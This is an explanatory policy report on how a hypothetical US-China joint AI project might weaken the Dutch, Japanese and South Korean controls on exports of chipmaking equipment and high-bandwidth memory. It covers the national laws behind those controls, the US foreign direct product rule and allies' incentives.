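# How Chinese participation in a joint AI project would affect allied semiconductor export controls

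## What do the United States and its allies restrict, and what would a joint AI project ask for?

An export control requires firms to get a government licence before selling certain goods abroad. Since October 2022, the United States has used export controls to keep China from buying the most advanced AI chips (processors built to train or run large AI models, such as Nvidia's H200) and the machines it would need to make its own. No single country produces everything needed to make these chips. American firms design most of them, a Taiwanese firm makes them, South Korean firms supply most of the memory, and the factory machines come mainly from the United States, the Netherlands and Japan. The American controls therefore work only as long as the other governments restrict their own firms or the United States finds a way to restrict those firms itself.

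A joint project here means a programme to develop advanced AI that several governments, including those of the United States and China, sponsor and oversee. No such project exists. If one did, its Chinese participants would probably need goods that the controls now keep from them, and the United States would have to relax some rules to allow those exports. The Dutch, Japanese and South Korean governments, whose firms have given up sales to China under the same policy, would then have to decide whether to keep restricting such sales.

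### From lithography to the data centre

Chipmaking depends first on lithography, the printing of circuit patterns on a silicon wafer. Lithography machines called steppers and scanners shine light through a photomask, a transparent plate that carries the pattern, and project the pattern onto the wafer. ASML in the Netherlands and Nikon and Canon in Japan make practically all of these machines. *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, published in early 2023 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, puts their combined share of the world market above 99 percent in 2019.

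Lithography machines differ by the light they use. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) is the newest generation and prints the finest patterns. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) is older and comes in several types, of which argon fluoride immersion is the most capable. No EUV machine has ever gone to China, and the Dutch government stopped granting export licences for EUV scanners in 2019. For DUV, CSIS inferred from the American rules and the advice of a US commission on AI that the governments had decided to restrict immersion machines, which would leave China free to buy the simpler "dry" ones. The rules that the Dutch and Japanese governments later published roughly matched this. China had no good substitute at the time. The DUV scanners of its leading maker, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, were more than fifteen years behind the Dutch and Japanese ones in the chips they could print, though that comparison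 is now almost four years old.

A factory also needs machines that deposit thin films on the wafer, etch them away and check the result. American firms are the dominant or only suppliers of several of these. Japanese firms lead in tools that process the light-sensitive coating on the wafer and in electron-beam tools that write photomasks. The term "chipmaking equipment" covers all of these tools as well as lithography machines.

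The American rules of 2022 require any buyer in China to have a licence for eleven types of machine that are useful only for advanced chips. If the buyer is a Chinese-owned company, the US Commerce Department applies a presumption of denial, which in practice is a ban. A much longer list covers machines that can make both old and new chips, and for those the licence requirement depends on what the factory produces. CSIS gives the example of SMIC, China's most advanced maker of processors, which in 2022 had some plants making 14-nanometre chips and others making 28- and 55-nanometre chips (the numbers label generations of technology, and smaller is newer). A general-purpose American machine could go to the 28-nanometre plant but not to the 14-nanometre one. How well this rule works depends on how much the seller knows about what happens after delivery, and the same would be true of an exemption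 for a joint project.

TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures nearly all leading AI chips. The United States applies its export controls to TSMC through the foreign direct product rule, which covers goods made abroad with American technology. Because TSMC's factories use some American machines, a Chinese firm cannot simply design a leading AI chip and have TSMC make it. The Taiwanese government said publicly that it would support enforcement of the rule.

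The controls also cover high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory dies stacked together and packaged beside the processor. Manufacturers use it because AI chips can process data faster than ordinary memory can supply it. Two South Korean firms, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most HBM, and the American firm Micron makes most of the rest. Chinese chip designers may not buy advanced HBM for their own processors, but a finished Nvidia chip's licence also covers the HBM inside it.

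The finished chips go into servers in data centres, and the restrictions on them are mostly American. The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. The best chip a Chinese buyer could get under licence in November 2026 was the H200, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described as Nvidia's second tier in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The events of 2025 and 2026 that led to H200 sales are covered later.

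Chinese companies have also rented computing power from data centres abroad. The Commerce Department issued a rule against this on 16 November 2026 (Associated Press, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, 2026). Overseas data centres that serve companies from China and some other countries must now identify their end users, and chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil face additional licensing requirements. A joint project that put its computers in Malaysia and let researchers log in from Beijing would therefore still be subject to American rules.

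### How the allies came in, 2022 to 2024

Washington consulted its allies before it published the rules of 7 October 2022 but acted alone. CSIS gives two reasons. Chinese chipmakers were buying equipment as fast as they could in expectation of controls, so delay would have let them buy more. The Biden administration also wanted to show that it would not ask allies to make sacrifices it was unwilling to make itself.

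By restricting sales before its allies did, the United States risked backfilling, in which suppliers in one country make the sales that another country has forbidden its own firms. Dutch and Japanese firms had seen little point in spending billions to compete in the types of equipment where American firms were strong, but a large Chinese market with no American competitors might have changed that. CSIS judged that China would probably need decades to replace the American machines alone, but could recover in as little as a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. Both figures are judgements with no calculation behind them. Even if the second is off by a factor of three, the gap between them explains why Washington cared so much about Dutch and Japanese export licensing.

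In late January 2023 the Netherlands and Japan agreed to join. Some officials preferred to call the result an "understanding" because the three governments had not worked out all the details. People with knowledge of the talks confirmed to CSIS that the Dutch and Japanese would restrict exports of advanced lithography equipment to China and keep their firms from backfilling. The governments published no text, probably to give China less reason to retaliate, so outsiders cannot cite any clause on what the Netherlands and Japan must do if the United States relaxes its own rules. *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* (Park, 2026) reports that the commitment was controversial in Tokyo, where some policymakers and industry leaders feared Chinese retaliation and the loss of Chinese customers.

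South Korea, by contrast, mainly needed relief from American controls in 2022, because Samsung and SK Hynix run large memory plants in China that depend on American equipment. The Commerce Department gave South Korean and Taiwanese companies one-year authorisations to keep supplying such plants. In December 2024 Washington added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to its controls and used the foreign direct product rule to cover the HBM that South Korean firms make at home. The same package extended American controls to more foreign-made equipment but included a country exemption for exports from Japan and the Netherlands, which had comparable controls of their own.

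By the end of 2024, the Netherlands and Japan were restricting equipment exports under their own laws, while South Korean firms were withholding memory chips largely because a US rule required it. This difference suggests that a change in US policy would affect the two arrangements differently.

### What the project would need

A joint project could ask for up to three kinds of relaxation.

| Relief | What Chinese participants could then obtain | Main suppliers | Ally most directly affected |
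|---|---|---|---|
| Chip relief | Finished AI chips, with the memory already inside | American designers, with TSMC as manufacturer | None of the three; South Korea gains some memory sales |
| Memory relief | HBM for processors that Chinese firms design | South Korea, and Micron in the United States | South Korea |
| Equipment relief | Machines, spare parts and servicing for Chinese chip factories | United States, Netherlands, Japan | Netherlands and Japan |

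The most obvious request is for looser controls on chips, since a project that trains a large model needs chips first. Washington could grant this alone, because Nvidia servers don't need Dutch or Japanese approval to be shipped to Shanghai. Any effect on Dutch or Japanese policy would be indirect: an American company would be earning money in China while ASML and its Japanese competitors were still turning away customers there.

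It is less clear that Beijing would want American chips. In November, Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" for the H200, which he attributed to China's effort to build its own chips. The Chinese government might therefore prefer to bring Chinese processors to the project. It would then be short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and would ask for looser controls on that, which would affect South Korea. South Korean firms would presumably welcome the sales, but their government would have to consider whether to impose its own restriction once the American one was lifted.

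Relaxing controls on chipmaking equipment is the hardest kind of relief to justify by the project's own needs, because a new factory takes years to produce anything and the partners could buy finished chips in the meantime. They might still ask for it if Beijing refused to depend on imports that Washington can cut off, or they might ask only for spare parts and servicing for machines that Chinese factories already own. Equipment relief would also be the hardest to reverse, because a lithography machine keeps printing chips for many years, for any customer the factory has.

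Any of the three could apply generally or only to the project. General relief would change the rule for ordinary Chinese buyers. A project exemption would cover only goods meant for the joint project, which in practice would mean a licence that names the site, the users and the purpose. The 2022 rules already distinguish between factories in China by ownership. The Commerce Department applies a presumption of denial to applications from Chinese-owned plants, but reviews applications from plants with, say, a South Korean owner case by case.

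Allies would have different objections to general relief and to a project exemption. Under general relief, a Dutch or Japanese firm can complain that its American competitors are selling to customers it must refuse. Under a project exemption, every firm must still refuse customers outside the project, so disputes would be about which firms may supply the project and whether the goods stay in it. Goods might leave through diversion, which means passing to a user or use that the licence does not cover. Displacement is harder to police because it breaks no rule. If a Chinese laboratory moves its work onto the project's imported chips, it can use its previous chips for other work, possibly military.

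### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

So far the United States and China have agreed to hold talks on AI, but not to develop it jointly. After President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry said the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). They established it during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September, with the stated purpose of exchanging views on risks and benefits. They also agreed on a communication channel for AI incidents, though the White House did not define an incident, as Stan noted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). In mid-November neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China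 AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote after the September agreement that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". A project overseen by several governments would presumably conflict with that position. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Trump said they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what the minimum was. The article also reported no breakthrough on chip controls. The rule on remote access had come out three days before the meeting. On this evidence, a joint project looks unlikely any time soon.

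AI cooperation and chip controls could still end up in the same bargain. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, written after the May summit, cited reports that trade negotiators on both sides were coordinating the AI talks, and predicted that the talks would turn to export controls. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

The allies are arguing with Washington about tighter controls. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would give the US government 150 days to assess whether allied controls on equipment are comparable to American ones, and would require the Commerce Department to extend American controls to the equipment of any ally that fell short. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in late November that the Netherlands "will not have its policies dictated to it," according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). On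 2 December the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise" and said he would raise it in Miami, according to *US bid to extend China tech curbs* (Chen, 2026). The Dutch object to American compulsion, which does not mean they want to sell China more. But a government that insists on setting its own policy can hardly be counted on to accept an exception to the controls because Washington has made one.

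An allied control could weaken because an American rule behind it lapses, because the ally no longer sees why its firms should forgo the sales, or because goods licensed for the project leak, leaving the control with less to protect. The question is which allied controls would weaken (the Dutch and Japanese controls on equipment, or the South Korean restraint on memory), by which of these routes, and after what relief (on chips, memory or equipment, and either general or limited to the project).

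## Which laws hold the Dutch, Japanese and Korean controls in place?

The Dutch and Japanese controls on chipmaking equipment are national law, so changing American rules would not repeal them. South Korea had no comparable law on HBM as of March 2025.

### Why the controls are national

Governments already coordinated export controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, successor to the Cold War committee COCOM. Its members keep common lists of weapons and dual-use goods (civilian goods with military uses) and write those lists into their own laws. *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* (Allen and Goldston, 2025), a survey of allied export law, explains why governments could not use the arrangement for the chip controls. Every member has to agree before an item joins the lists, members can usually add items only once a year, and a new item can take up to three years even in favourable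 conditions. The European Commission has complained that Russia, which is a member, blocked important controls on emerging technologies. The founding document also states that the arrangement "will not be directed against any state or group of states".

The Dutch and Japanese governments therefore put the additional equipment on national lists. This was quicker, but it also made the controls easier to undo. Removing an item from the Wassenaar list requires consensus, just as adding one does, whereas either government can shorten its national list by itself without breaching any published agreement.

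### The Netherlands

EU law provides the framework for the Dutch controls, but the European Commission can neither order them nor stop the Dutch from repealing them. Annex I of the EU Dual-Use Regulation of 2021 is a common list that follows the multilateral lists, and Article 9 allows a member state to require licences for further items for reasons of public security or human rights. The Dutch Strategic Goods Decree of 2008 refers to both. The Dutch government relied on Article 9 in June 2023 when it issued its Regulation on Advanced Production Equipment for Semiconductors. It extended the controls to less advanced DUV lithography machines in September 2024, and to some measuring equipment and optimisation software from April 2025.

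Dutch exporters apply to the Central Import and Export Office for licences. In 2023 the trade minister described the policy as "country-neutral" and said that officials weigh the product, its use, the end user and the destination case by case. The government could therefore grant or refuse a licence for a joint project's scanner without amending the regulation. It could also weaken the control by granting licences generously while the regulation stayed in force.

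Dutch law has less power than American law to control exports of unlisted goods. The United States has an Entity List, which names foreign companies and institutions that need a licence for goods other buyers can get freely. The Netherlands has no equivalent, and to single out a Chinese company it would need EU sanctions, which require unanimity among the member states. Dutch end-use controls do apply to unlisted goods, but only those intended for weapons of mass destruction, certain military uses or cyber-surveillance, not for making advanced chips. A Chinese plant that makes 7-nanometre processors can therefore receive an unlisted Dutch machine but not an American machine of the same kind.

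Dutch controls have a similar gap in servicing. American rules forbid US citizens and companies from helping advanced chip plants in China even when no controlled goods are involved, but Dutch rules on services have no such provision. The evidence on what ASML does is mixed. Allen and Goldston mention an allegation that the Dutch government declined to renew the company's licence to service and supply parts for machines in China. Chris McGuire, who worked on export controls at the White House and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, told a congressional subcommittee in *Protecting the Foundation* (2025) that allied firms still kept staff at plants belonging to SMIC and Huawei. Refusing a licence for listed parts would not stop other maintenance, which may explain why the two accounts differ. McGuire thinks China probably could not keep its DUV machines running without ASML's help.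 If that is right, a joint project that wanted only maintenance for Dutch machines might need little from the Dutch government.

### Japan

Japan's controls come from the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act of 1949, which covers goods in Article 48 and technology in Article 25. The government can go beyond the multilateral lists when it judges that an export would obstruct "the maintenance of international peace and security". In March 2023 the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) used this power to announce licence requirements for 23 types of chipmaking equipment. In January 2025 it announced requirements for 21 more items, including more chipmaking equipment.

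Japan's trade ministry, METI, has more discretion over exports than one would expect from its control list. Japan reportedly did not adopt the American presumption of denial, so METI can approve a sale that Washington would refuse almost automatically. Its minister also said in 2023 that the measures were not aimed at any particular country.

Unlike the Dutch government, METI keeps a list of suspect end users. The entities on it have links to weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. Japan's controls on end use and services also concern weapons of mass destruction. Allen and Goldston found no ally that had publicly listed Chinese AI and chip companies as the United States has.

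Japanese law also has no counterpart to the American rule on goods made abroad. In 2019 Japan began requiring individual licences for exports of certain chemicals to South Korea, among them hydrogen fluoride. Japanese firms responded by making the chemicals at subsidiaries in South Korea, according to a World Bank analysis that Allen and Goldston cite. This was legal, and it defeated much of the purpose of the licensing requirement. An equipment maker would find it harder to move a production line for precision machines abroad, but Japanese controls would not cover the machines made there either.

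Japan and the Netherlands announced their controls in March 2023, but Japan did not start enforcing them until July and the Netherlands until September. Chinese firms used the interval to stockpile. China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, mostly from those two countries, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022. An ally that dropped a control for a joint project and later reinstated it could expect another rush of orders before the new rule took effect.

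### South Korea

South Korea controls dual-use goods under its Foreign Trade Act. The trade ministry lists the goods that need a licence and issues the licences. Its list follows Wassenaar and three other multilateral regimes, and until August 2024 it could include only goods those regimes had agreed to control. An amendment that month allowed the ministry to add goods under "equivalent multilateral export control cooperation", a phrase that could cover an informal group such as the United States, the Netherlands and Japan. As of March 2025, the government had not used this power for advanced chips, memory or equipment. South Korea's end-use controls concern weapons of mass destruction, and its list of forbidden buyers follows UN Security Council sanctions.

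A separate statute, the Act on Prevention of Divulgence and Protection of Industrial Technology, restrains Korean chip firms by requiring companies to get the ministry's approval before they export any of 76 "national core technologies". The American chip industry's trade association has said that the Korean government used the act many times to stop transfers to China that might hurt Korean competitiveness. Because the act protects know-how, it could keep SK Hynix from giving a Chinese partner its method for making memory, but not from selling that partner finished memory.

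### How an American rule covers foreign goods

The American foreign direct product rule fills some of these gaps. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, sets out the basic test in *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*. A foreign-made item comes under American regulations if it is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if it is made in a plant that is itself such a product or whose major equipment is.

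The department has written several versions of the rule for different goods and buyers. Two of them, for chipmaking equipment, date from December 2024, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) sets out how they work. A company selling a machine from outside the United States would go through these steps:

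1. It checks whether the machine is of a type that the rule covers.
2. It looks for an American link. For chipmaking equipment, the links now include any component from a plant that uses American tools, and a single chip in the control electronics is enough. The bureau found American tools so widespread in chip factories that it presumes every chip has this link.
3. It considers where the machine is going. One version of the rule covers certain advanced machines bound for China and other countries under an American arms embargo. The other covers a longer list of machines for companies that Washington has marked on the Entity List over their role in advanced chipmaking.
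4. If the machine meets all these conditions, American regulations apply to it. The company then checks separately whether they require a licence for this sale and whether any exclusion removes the requirement.
5. If no exclusion applies, it needs a licence from Washington, even if no American takes part in the sale and the machine never enters the United States.

McGuire considers the rule almost impossible to design around because nearly every modern machine contains a chip. A Dutch scanner would easily pass the second step. ASML does not need an American licence under this rule because the country exemption applies at the fourth step.

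### Who is exempt, and on what condition

A machine needs no American licence under the country-wide version of the rule if its exporter is in a listed country and has no headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another embargoed country. An exporter in an unlisted country can get the same exemption for a particular type of machine if that country has an equivalent control on it. The version for companies on the Entity List also generally exempts the listed countries.

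The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742* lists 33 countries: Japan, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and 29 in Europe, including the Netherlands and Germany. South Korea and Taiwan are not on it. The supplement was still in the regulations in February 2026, according to CustomsMobile's republished copy, *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742*. The exemption appears to have survived since then, because the MATCH Act, which could override it, was still a bill in December 2026. On 16 November, the Commerce Department repealed a separate Biden-era global licensing rule on AI chips, according to Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026).

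A listed country keeps its exemption even if its controls do not match American ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security justified the list by noting that these governments belong to the multilateral regimes and have the authority to control key equipment, but it did not require them to use that authority. If the Netherlands shortened its control list after an American relaxation, ASML's newly unrestricted machines would not automatically fall back under the American rule. The United States would first have to remove the Netherlands from the exemption list, a serious diplomatic step against an ally that had only followed the American example.

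In November 2025, McGuire proposed that the United States suspend all 33 exemptions and restore each one when that country's controls fully matched its own. He wrote that the United States took the same general approach when it built the export control coalition against Russia in 2022. If an ally could not or would not match the American controls, the American rule could cover only what the ally's controls did not.

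His case rests on sales that allied firms made where American firms could not. A congressional investigation found that ASML and Tokyo Electron, Japan's leading equipment maker, more than tripled their revenue from restricted Chinese buyers between 2022 and 2024, while their total revenue from China grew by only 50 percent. This is good evidence of backfilling, although the period includes months before the allied controls took effect and ends before the 2025 additions.

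Under the proposal, an American exception for a joint project would be enough to allow a Dutch sale that only the American rule blocked. An ally that matched the American controls would regain its exemption, and the project would again need that ally's consent.

### What the Korean restraint on memory rests on

The American control on HBM, also from December 2024, is based on memory bandwidth density, which is the gigabytes of data a memory stack can move per second divided by its area in square millimetres. Exporting a stack with a density above 2 to China requires a licence. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, every HBM stack then in production exceeded that threshold.

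The bureau said it controlled HBM because Chinese-designed AI chips depended on imports of it, and because it wanted to slow China's effort to make its own. It applied the control to Korean-made stacks through an older version of the foreign direct product rule, written for advanced computing goods. The country exclusion described above is part of the equipment controls, and the bureau did not add one to the HBM licence requirement. Allen and Goldston thought South Korea might win an exemption if it adopted equivalent controls. For HBM, an exemption would seem to require the United States to amend its rules again.

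There is fairly strong evidence that US law, rather than Korean law, restrains South Korean sales of HBM to China. South Korea's control list followed multilateral lists that did not include the new chip controls. US officials concluded in December 2024 that South Korea had no equivalent controls, and by March 2025 it had still not used its new power to add any. The US ban on shipping standalone HBM to China remained in force in November 2026, according to The Information's *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea*. If the US lifted the ban, Korean firms could sell without any decision by their own government. The main uncertainty is whether South Korea has added HBM to its own list since March 2025. If it has, Korean firms would still need a Korean licence after the US ban ended.

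Seoul could also try to impose a control after Washington had relaxed its own, but this might be hard to justify under the 2024 amendment, which allows the ministry to list goods as part of cooperation with other countries. If the United States had repealed its HBM control altogether, there might be no such cooperation to cite. If it had relaxed the control only for a joint project, the general control would remain, and Seoul would have a better argument for joining it.

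Under the existing American rule, the bureau presumes that it will approve HBM licences for recipients in China that have no headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another embargoed country, and that it will deny the rest. A joint project headquartered in Switzerland might therefore get a licence, even for a site in China, though it is hard to say who the "ultimate parent" of a body run by several governments would be.

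Another exception lets American and allied companies send stacks that score below 3.3 to packaging plants in China that such companies own and operate. The senders must track the stacks going out and coming back, and resolve or report any discrepancy. This exception is only partly useful as a model for a project exemption, because a joint project would keep the memory in China, so no supplier could count it on its return.

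### Two cases

If Washington licensed several thousand H200s for a project data centre in Shanghai, no allied control would lapse. The chip licence would also cover the memory inside the chips, but SK Hynix would still need an American licence to send separate HBM stacks to Huawei. ASML would still need a Dutch licence for its listed machines, and Tokyo Electron would still need a Japanese one. The Dutch or Japanese government might decide to grant more licences after seeing Nvidia make the sale, but that would be a political choice.

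If the project used Chinese processors and Washington lifted its HBM rule for deliveries to the project, Samsung and SK Hynix could ship as soon as the exemption took effect. Under Korean law as it stood in March 2025, the sale would not need Seoul's approval, and Korean export law would give Seoul little basis for asking where the memory went unless someone suspected a link to weapons of mass destruction. Washington would have to police the exemption largely by itself, for goods that had never passed through the United States. The American rule would still bar HBM sales to other Chinese buyers. If Washington repealed the rule for everyone, Korea's restraint on those sales would end too.

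The Dutch and Japanese controls would stay in place under either version of HBM relief. A Chinese memory company that wanted to make its own HBM for the project would still need Dutch or Japanese licences for the listed machines, even if the United States also granted relief for equipment. The United States could free American machines for the project, along with Korean machines restricted only by its foreign direct product rule, but an ASML immersion scanner would still need a Dutch licence.

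## Why would an ally keep its controls if Washington relaxed its own?

If Washington relaxed its rules, the Netherlands and Japan would keep their equipment controls only as long as they thought the controls were worth the lost sales. If Washington also relaxed its rules on memory chips, South Korea's exports would stay restricted only if Seoul thought it worth introducing a control of its own.

### What an ally gets from restraint

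An ally may restrict sales because it thinks a better-armed China would threaten it. This motive depends least on Washington, but it seems to be weaker among the allies than in the United States. *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* (Reinsch et al., 2024) says that American arguments about the Chinese military had reportedly failed to convince allied governments, partly because the EU and others see the threat differently. Allies took these arguments more seriously for tools that make 7-nanometre processors than for tools that make flash memory, and talks on a fuller agreement with the Netherlands and Japan reportedly broke down over memory and older processors. Even the Dutch refusal to license EUV machines followed American lobbying. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* cites Reuters reporting that Washington persuaded the Dutch government in July 2019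 to cancel a licence for SMIC.

Reciprocity is a separate motive. Washington moved first in 2022 partly to show that it would share the costs, but CSIS's account doesn't establish that this changed any ally's mind. If it did help, relaxing American controls would take back part of what Washington offered the Dutch and Japanese governments. The EU's trade commissioner, Maros Sefcovic, appealed to a similar principle on 30 November 2026, saying that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", as quoted in Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). He was objecting to the MATCH Act, but the allies would not have agreed to an exception that Washington negotiated with Beijing alone, either.

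Allies may also fear that Washington would penalize them, for example by extending American rules to their firms. This fear would probably fade if American firms were making the same sales.

Finally, allies value American favours. The American authorisations for South Korean chip plants in China spared the South Korean economy a major shock, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy, a programme of the German Marshall Fund. *Selling the Forges of the Future* (2025), by the US House Select Committee on the CCP, proposes tariff cuts and joint investment in the equipment industry as further rewards for allies that align their controls. Park likewise argues that Washington must offset the uneven costs its controls impose on allied economies. He adds that reported disagreements inside the Trump administration over selling China the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip than the H200, made American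 policy look less credible. An ally that doubts the policy will last will also value the rewards less.

### What restraint costs

The obvious cost of keeping the controls is lost sales. The five largest toolmakers (Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, ASML and Tokyo Electron) earned $38 billion in China in 2024, or 39 percent of their revenue, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. A toolmaker would not necessarily lose all of its Chinese revenue under a ban, though. Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, said that if China were shut out, "the fabs would be built somewhere else". ASML's finance chief told investors in July 2024 that the company bases its sales forecasts on global demand for wafers, regardless of which country makes them.

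This reasoning applies well to ASML, because anyone building an advanced chip factory needs its scanners. It applies less well to a company whose competitors can still sell to China. If Tokyo Electron has to refuse an order for an etching machine and Lam may accept it, the factory still gets built in China, with Lam's machine. Relaxing American controls would therefore make Japan's controls more costly for Japan, even if its rules stayed the same.

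Chinese retaliation is harder to estimate because it depends on a decision in Beijing, but it might well grow if Washington relaxed its controls. While three governments restrict sales, China has to punish all of them or explain why it has picked one. If the Netherlands were the only one still restricting sales, it would be an easy target for China.

### A condition for keeping a control

One can put these motives and costs into a simple condition. An ally keeps a control when:

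**security value × share of supply denied + what Washington adds ≥ lost sales + retaliation**

The security value is what the ally would gain if China could not get the good at all. The share denied is the fraction of the supply, from 0 to 1, that China goes without after smuggling, Chinese production and sales by other countries. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) warns that when countries act alone, circumvention tends to happen in the gaps between their rules. Such gaps would lower the share denied. What Washington adds includes rewards for keeping the control and penalties for dropping it.

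Suppose, using invented numbers, that an ally puts the security value of cutting off the whole supply of a good at 8 and the total costs of its control at 6. If the control denies 90 percent of the supply, the benefit is 7.2 and the ally keeps the control without American help. If American firms then start selling the same good and the share denied falls to 60 percent, the benefit drops to 4.8, and Washington must offer help worth 1.2 for the ally to keep the control. If the ally sees an even chance that Washington will deliver, the promised help has to be worth 2.4. With these numbers, the ally needs no help as long as the control denies at least 75 percent of the supply.

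Reciprocity has no separate term because it can affect several of the existing ones. When American goods can replace the ally's, American sales lower the share denied. When they can't, relaxed American controls may still make the ally's lost sales harder to defend in parliament, which raises the cost. If this raised the costs in the example from 6 to 7.5, a control that denied 0.9 of the supply would fail, because 7.2 is less than 7.5. Relaxing American chip controls could undermine the Dutch controls in this way even if no additional scanners reached China.

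The condition is crude because it treats a government as one actor, although ASML's shareholders bear much of the cost and the whole alliance shares the benefit. A Dutch government that considered only Dutch security would restrict exports less than the allies as a group would want.

In *Bystander on the Fence*, the economists Morgan and Xia (2026) model a related problem. One country imposes sanctions on another, and both can bid for the support of a third, which joins a side only if that side's payments leave it well enough off. They fitted the model to sanctions on Russian oil, treating India and China together as the third country, and found that the data best matched cooperation between those two and Russia. They estimated that the sanctions could have been about 70 percent more effective if India and China had acted independently or the sanctioning countries had made them a better offer.

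That estimate doesn't carry over to chips, because the model concerns tariffs on goods the target sells, whereas chip controls withhold goods the target wants to buy. The bidding does seem relevant, though. Beijing could offer an ally large orders or secure mineral supplies in return for dropping a control, and the ally would have to give up that offer to keep the control. In the model, neither bidder can credibly promise so much that it would be better off acting alone. By the same logic, if Washington had just decided that China could have a certain type of machine, it would have little reason to pay Japan to withhold the Japanese version.

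### Would chip relief make equipment controls pointless?

An ally would have a reason to relax its controls too. The allies restrict chipmaking equipment largely to limit China's computing power. If China can import that computing power as finished Nvidia chips, the Netherlands and Japan are giving up sales to prevent something that is happening anyway.

How far this is true depends on how many chips China can import and how many it wants. Suppose, for illustration, that Chinese factories can make 300,000 AI chips a year under the equipment controls and could make 1 million without them, so the controls deny China 700,000 chips a year. Washington then allows China to import 500,000.

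- If Chinese users want every chip they can get, they have 800,000 with the equipment controls and would have 1.5 million without them. The controls still deny 700,000.
- If Chinese users want only 1 million chips, they have 800,000 with the controls and would have 1 million without them. The controls now deny only 200,000.
- If imports are unlimited, the controls deny no computing power at all, though they keep China reliant on foreign suppliers.

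China is probably much closer to the first case. The House Select Committee on the CCP cites a US government assessment that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips in 2025. Another estimate put Huawei's output of its best chip at 800,000 in 2025, thanks to stockpiled components, and at around 300,000 in 2026 if memory stayed scarce. American companies were expected to install more than 14 million AI chips in the United States in 2025. With a gap that large, Chinese users could presumably take a capped volume of imports and still want every chip that Chinese factories could make. *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, also credits the equipment controls with significantly setting back China's AI chipmaking. A few thousand H200s for a joint project would hardly reduce that setback.

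The opposing argument is that relaxing chip controls makes equipment controls more valuable. As long as China imports its best chips and cannot make equivalents, the United States can threaten to cut it off, and the equipment controls preserve that threat. The committee describes control over chips and over the means of making them as two separate "tools of deterrence". This is difficult for the alliance because the threat would belong mainly to Washington. The Netherlands would give up scanner sales to protect American leverage, and could reasonably ask for something in return.

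China's behaviour counts against this dependence argument. According to CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* (2026), the Chinese government has told companies to avoid American chips "unless absolutely necessary" and reportedly plans to cap imports of advanced ones. The article cites a projection by the market research firm TrendForce that Chinese suppliers would take half of the country's AI chip market in 2026. CSIS's *True Impact* study concludes that no change in American or allied policy would persuade China to stop pursuing self-reliance in equipment.

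But if Chinese firms buy few American chips, it is also harder to argue that China gets the computing power anyway, because its imports would not make up for the chips it cannot produce. The security case for equipment controls would therefore remain about as strong if Washington relaxed chip controls only enough to supply a joint project, or if the relaxation drew as few orders as the H200 had in November. Resentment of Nvidia's sales would be a greater danger to the Dutch and Japanese controls.

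### Sole suppliers and competitive markets

Equipment relief would affect the share denied more directly, but only for machines that American firms make.

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV lithography machines. Even if Washington abolished all its controls, no American company could sell China one, so the Dutch control would be as effective as before and the Netherlands could maintain it alone. The main threat to its effectiveness is China's effort to build its own machines. According to CSIS's article on localisation, scientists in Shenzhen have reportedly built an EUV machine with help from former ASML engineers and parts from older ASML machines. If China can turn it into a reliable production tool, the Dutch control will become less effective whatever Washington does.

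Etching machines are at the other extreme. The American firms Lam and Applied Materials compete with Japan's Tokyo Electron, and two Chinese firms, AMEC and Naura, sell simpler models. If American firms could sell freely to China, a Japanese refusal would deny China very little.

Tokyo Electron also makes resist processing tools, which handle the wafer's light-sensitive coating. Tokyo Electron and Screen, another Japanese company, have 96 percent of that market, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Beyond TSMC and EUV*. Japan could therefore have good reason to keep its control on one of Tokyo Electron's products and drop it on another.

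| Product | Main suppliers | Effect if American firms could sell it to China |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML | The Dutch control denies as much as before |
| Immersion DUV lithography | ASML and Nikon | No direct effect, but the Netherlands and Japan must both hold |
| Resist processing | Tokyo Electron and Screen | Japan's control denies almost as much as before |
| Atomic layer deposition (films one atom thick) | ASM of the Netherlands, several Japanese firms, Lam | Allied controls deny less, depending on how much Lam can supply |
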